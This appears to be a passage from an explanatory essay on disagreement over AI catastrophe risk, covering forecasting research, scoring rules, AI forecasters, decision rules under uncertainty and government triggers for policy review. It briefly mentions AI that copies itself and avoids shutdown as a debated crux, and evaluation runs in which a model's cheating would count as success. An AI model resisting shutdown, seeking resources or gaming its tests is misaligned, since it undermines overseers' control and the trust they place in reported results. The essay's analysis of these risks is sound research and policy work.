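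When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many detailed ways events could unfold, foxes raised their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Open-minded people who read many AI scenarios may make the same mistake.

The explanations that Karvetski and colleagues studied fit Tetlock's finding fairly well. People who oversimplified, or who considered only the details of the case, tended to be less accurate, and so did forecasts made with extreme confidence. But after allowing for other patterns, explanations that called an outcome inevitable or impossible were associated with slightly more accurate forecasts. Many geopolitical questions are about events that almost never happen, so a firm "no" is often right.

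It's less clear that hedgehogs do worse at forecasting AI. Since 2021, people whose big idea is that more computing power keeps producing more capable AI have forecast benchmark results well, while superforecasters, who tend to be foxes, have repeatedly underestimated them. But Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which relied heavily on that idea, was much more accurate about technology than about politics and culture.

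Forecasting from one big idea may work when a single force drives the result, as computing power seems to have done for many benchmarks. Most of the questions Tetlock's experts answered depended on many forces at once, as the social effects of AI do. If that is why the experts with one big idea did poorly, his warning applies more to forecasts of AI's effects on society than to forecasts of its abilities. It also applies to sceptics whose one big idea is that technology always spreads slowly.

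### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposite views on AI risk would agree more if they had enough time to talk. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The 22 participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in the subject. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended these experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

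Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

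The discussion contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger issue, and wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have advanced for years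 without showing this ability.

Even so, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. For the pair in the middle of the range, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Many other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of AI systems trying to gain power. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's effect on the economy over the next few years.

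The two groups gave similar answers to some questions, despite their different headline forecasts. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When the Institute asked about disaster over the next 1,000 years, counting outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group gave 40%.

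Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the harm humans have done to less intelligent species and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

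The study shows that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. It doesn't show how common this is, because the Institute chose participants who strongly disagreed. The 5% figure also relies on participants predicting how they would react to future evidence, which people may do badly.

Pooling the two groups' forecasts doesn't resolve the dispute, because the result depends on how they are combined. The mean of the two final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. The mean is right for a reader who thinks one group is correct and considers each equally likely to be. For a reader who gives the concerned group only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the weighted mean is about 2%.

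### Why estimates close to zero are risky

Under a weighted mean, a very low estimate also requires high confidence that much higher estimates are wrong. A sceptic whose overall estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to the possibility that the right figure is 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. Someone who estimates 20% can be much less sure that the sceptics are wrong. For example, a forecaster whose own argument puts the risk at 40%, but who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right, arrives at about 20%.

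Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A scientist may present an argument that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. But the argument might contain a mistake, so the overall chance is:

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

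Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Such mistakes happen in careful work. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to produce about six megatons. It produced 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

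Some risks stay tiny under this formula. If the risk is only one in 10,000 even when the argument is wrong, the total in the example is about two in a million. People can be very confident that a lottery ticket will lose, because they know how the lottery works and have seen many draws. The formula also applies to confident predictions of doom. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 81%.

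The logarithmic score heavily penalizes this kind of overconfidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.69 on every question.

| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.105 |
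| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| One in a million | 0.999998 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance hardly any more than one who said 1%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first forecaster three times as much as the second, and if a forecaster said zero, the penalty is infinite and no later success can make up for it. Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the expected logarithmic score only if the true chance is below about 0.4%.

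A probability of zero also can't be revised, because evidence changes a forecast by multiplying its odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who truly gave AI catastrophe no chance would keep that view whatever happened, as would someone who was 100% sure of it.

### Can AI forecasters settle the dispute?

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Most of these systems are language models that a company has set up to search for information, make several forecasts and combine them. If they forecast as well as the best people and have no career or reputation to protect, they might seem ideal for judging a dispute that humans can't settle.

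The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In October Harford put superforecasters at 68.9 and the best AI systems at 68.8. Both are still far from the 100 that perfect forecasts would score, and answering 50% every time would score 50.

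Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses, and the Institute itself acknowledged that the age of the forecasts was a problem.

A later test avoids that problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily have been chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding the other bots made the pooled forecast worse.

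AI systems do some parts of forecasting much faster than people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He had doubted AI forecasting systems a year earlier and now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also finds that these systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

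Some of the AI models' accuracy may come from copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that on some ForecastBench questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that 442 scored worse than the market price. None clearly beat it, and neither did the superforecasters. Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast an interest rate decision, but there is no price of similar quality for extinction by 2100.

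Agreement among AI systems is also weak evidence on distant questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three forecasts could be right, or they could share the same mistake because they were based on similar material.

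AI forecasters seem to be weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September. A system that learns from human writing about AI may also learn the caution that made human forecasts too low.

A perfect record on short-term questions wouldn't settle how much weight extreme views should get, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. Even if an AI forecaster predicted 2030 perfectly, much of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration would remain.

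AI forecasters may be more useful for finding better cruxes. The human participants could examine only a limited number of them in eight weeks, while one of Alexander's forecasts took five minutes and cost $8. A research team could ask an AI system about thousands of possible events and how much each would change the risk of catastrophe.

This depends on how well AI systems make conditional forecasts. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The Institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study this. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to check forecasts of its effects. They can't do that with real events, but a system that forecasts the game well might still be wrong about AI.

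## When should an unlikely outcome still shape decisions?

Homeowners who don't expect a fire still buy fire insurance because they think the possible loss is large compared with the premium. People who disagree about AI can use the same reasoning to check whether their disagreement affects what they should do.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 2,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability. If the probability without the precaution is *p*, the precaution saves an average of ½ × *p* × 2,000 = 1,000*p* units. A precaution that costs 1 unit therefore saves more than it costs, on average, if *p* is above 0.1%, and one that costs 100 units does so if *p* is above 10%.

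In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The precaution is worth 1.2 units to the sceptic and 200 units to the concerned participant. Both should buy it at a price of 1 unit, but only the concerned participant should buy it at 100. Their disagreement about probability affects the decision only if the price is between 1.2 and 200 units.

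This example assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the loss, that the precaution works, and that nobody has a better use for the money, but people dispute all three.

### Losses without a limit

If the catastrophe cost 2 million units, the 100-unit precaution would be worth taking at any risk above 0.01%, and the sceptic should accept it too. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that some people consider extinction an almost immeasurable loss because it would prevent all future human lives. To them, almost any precaution seems worth taking, however small the risk.

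Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. Suppose the wallet holds 10 coins, the mugger promises 100 trillion, and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will pay. The expected payout is 100 coins, more than the 10 he would give up, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal halves his estimate of the probability, the mugger can keep the expected payout the same by doubling the promised reward.

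One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but then a person could dismiss a large danger by dividing it into scenarios that each fall below the cut-off. Another is to assume a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. A third is to believe larger promises less. If a promise ten times larger is less than a tenth as credible, the expected gain shrinks as the promise grows.

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman described a similar problem in climate policy. The worst disasters dominate a calculation only if their probability falls slowly enough as they get larger. In the table, a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely with a thin tail, but only ten times less likely with a fat one.

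| Size of loss | Chance (thin tail) | Expected loss | Chance (fat tail) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 10 |

The thin tail's total never goes much above 11, however many rows there are, but each row of the fat tail adds another 10, so its total depends on where the calculation stops.

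Weitzman argued that climate damage may have a fat tail because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming. Under his assumptions, the expected loss is infinite. He concluded that a precise-looking cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on guesses about the worst cases, not that society should spend everything on preventing climate damage. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, including very strong aversion to risk.

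AI forecasters have even less data about the worst cases, so a single figure for the expected loss from AI deserves at least as much suspicion. But concern about AI isn't automatically a case of Pascal's mugging. A risk of 0.12% is about one in 830, and engineers routinely guard against much rarer accidents. The comparison fits a project better if it would lower the risk by one in a trillion and its supporters justify it by the number of people who might live in the future.

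### When precautions do harm

Precautions can do harm that is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than start-ups can, and that limits on open models could leave a few companies in control. Badly designed rules could also weaken the AI tools people use for defence. Nobody can count the innovations researchers never pursued, so these harms are easy to overlook.

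A precaution can also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it halves the probability of catastrophe and a 40% chance that it raises the probability by half. On average it lowers the risk by only a tenth. The 1-unit precaution is then worth taking only if the risk is above 0.5%, and the 100-unit one only if it is above 50%. The sceptic should now reject even the 1-unit precaution, and the concerned participant should no longer accept the 100-unit one.

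Kapoor and Narayanan think trying to stop powerful AI from spreading could backfire in this way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare this effort with controlling nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of treaties, inspections and diplomacy. Those controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a government relied on restrictions and they failed, society would have few other defences.

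The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The encryption case shows that governments can overreact, but the nuclear case counts partly against Kapoor and Narayanan, because few people would abandon nuclear controls over their very high cost. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips a "modest intervention" and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

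### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is resilience. Following Marchant and Stevens, they define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes preparing so that an attack or accident does less damage.

When computer worms began spreading over the internet, people responded by improving security rather than restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and fixed it faster. Governments can take a similar approach to biological attacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not the instructions came from AI.

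Narayanan and Kapoor call many of these measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They also favour open models and competition between AI companies, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

A "no regret" measure can still cost money. Suppose securing hospitals' computers costs 100 units, prevents 99 units of damage from ordinary cybercrime, and halves the risk of catastrophe. Halving the risk then has a net cost of 1 unit, so even the sceptic who puts that risk at 0.12% should support the measure.

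This helps explain why people with opposite views of AI can support the same policy. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

Resilience is least useful against an outcome from which nobody could recover. It is also hard to achieve because legislators must fund it and many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president can sometimes restrict companies by executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience is poor. A fair comparison would therefore be between the resilience governments are likely to achieve and restrictions they are likely to enforce imperfectly.

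### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision-making is a more formal way to choose without agreed probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in a 2003 book for RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts test a plan in a computer model under very many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

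One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table gives invented total costs for three plans.

| Plan | AI progress stops early | Danger develops slowly | Danger develops quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Build expertise and defences | 10 | 60 | 1,300 | 300 |
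| Impose strict limits now | 400 | 450 | 1,000 | 400 |

Building expertise and defences has the smallest maximum regret. For example, if danger develops quickly, this option costs 300 more than strict limits, while waiting costs 1,000 more than strict limits.

This method avoids arguments about probability, but it still requires judgement. If building defences cost 1,500 in the fast case instead of 1,300, its largest regret would be 500 and the method would favour strict limits. Someone could also determine the result by adding a far-fetched future with enormous losses, which is the same problem as Pascal's mugging, so analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

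### RAND's recommendations

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended using AGI forecasts to build scenarios. They think governments should prepare for fast AI progress the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to show how a decision would change the outcome, and governments to set triggers, which are observable events that would make them reassess their plans.

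Their other five recommendations concern better information:

- using a wider range of forecasting methods
- having independent researchers test influential models
- funding continuous tests of AI outside the companies that build it
- monitoring several indicators in real time, because annual reviews may be too slow
- tracking, inside AI companies, how much AI research is automated

Sarma and colleagues would start different policies at different times. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are measurable, but governments need to prepare the systems in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years.

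They give two examples of triggers that would require people to revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios. One is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

### Has AI passed the triggers?

AI is close to the first trigger but hasn't clearly passed it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of recent public models at about a working week. At the latest rate, it would double to two weeks by about March 2027. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

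The answer also depends on how people interpret the trigger. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so a model with a one-week horizon may already complete some two-week tasks. The horizon also changes with the scoring rules. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would have reached almost seven working weeks in June.

However, real projects require more judgement than most test tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

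The second trigger is harder to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put the overall figure at 23% in March.

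The 46% figure is close to 50% but measures something different. If researchers gave agents 60% of their work and the agents completed 46% of that, AI would have automated about 28% of the research. The remaining work might also include the most important decisions, since people at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho (2026) proposes a new way to track research automation, named after the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation.

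Under Anthropic's own trigger, Cotra explains, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its share sale document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's November estimate that progress had roughly doubled, Cotra thought the company had already met it. So even when a trigger is numerical, people may disagree about whether it has been met when they need to make a decision.

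Sarma and colleagues anticipated this problem. They warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without policy changing dramatically. In April they listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below experts, and by September AI had scored 94% on it.

It makes more sense for a trigger to start a review than to impose a particular law. Weak evidence is enough to justify a review because it imposes little burden, while a ban on open models would impose a far greater one and need much stronger evidence. AI is close enough to both of RAND's examples for governments to revise their slower scenarios now, without first settling the definitions.

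### When a trigger comes too late

Waiting for a trigger is risky if the response takes longer than the change. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and hire the people to enforce it. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in those two years. To be ready when AI can do a month of human work, the government would have to start when the time horizon was about 1.6 hours, which is roughly the level the best models reached in mid-2025.

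In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate before anyone knows which regulations will be needed. They write that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." They recommend reporting requirements, government testing of new models, secure ways to share information with allies, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to place only a negligible burden on AI companies.

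This is a good argument for cheap preparation, but Winter and Bullock take it too far. They write that if transformative AI may arrive soon, "virtually anything" that even marginally improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. That reasoning would justify the 100-unit precaution as easily as the 1-unit one. Sarma and colleagues warn that supporters of safety spending can defend any increase by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

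Preparation may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of their proposals won't be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do fastest.

A trigger is also useless if nobody outside a company can see that AI has passed it. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, but companies may have stronger unreleased ones. Even outsiders who see internal evidence may be unable to share it, as with the redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

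Companies' own checks aren't a reliable substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A trigger set at full automation would miss that acceleration.

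### Harms already present

Planning for extreme outcomes can take money and attention away from problems that AI is already causing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first. It also cites evidence that progress had slowed by mid-2025. Later results have made that evidence out of date, but the argument about limited resources doesn't depend on it.

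If the budget in the original example is limited, the sceptic and the concerned participant can disagree even about a cheap precaution. Suppose that spending 1 unit to fight AI-assisted fraud would prevent 3 units of harm this year. The precaution against catastrophe is then the better use of the money only if it saves more than 3 units, which requires a risk above 0.3% instead of 0.1%. By the sceptic's estimate, it saves only 1.2 units, so the sceptic should fund the work on fraud first. The concerned participant should choose the precaution, because by their estimate it saves 200.

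The probability of an extreme scenario matters less when the same spending also reduces present harms. Securing hospitals' computers protects patients from today's criminals as well as from more capable AI later. Research on controlling a superintelligence may do little about present harms, so its value depends much more on how likely the extreme scenario is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% has a strong reason to fund that research, while someone who puts it at 0.12% may reasonably spend the money on preventing fraud instead.
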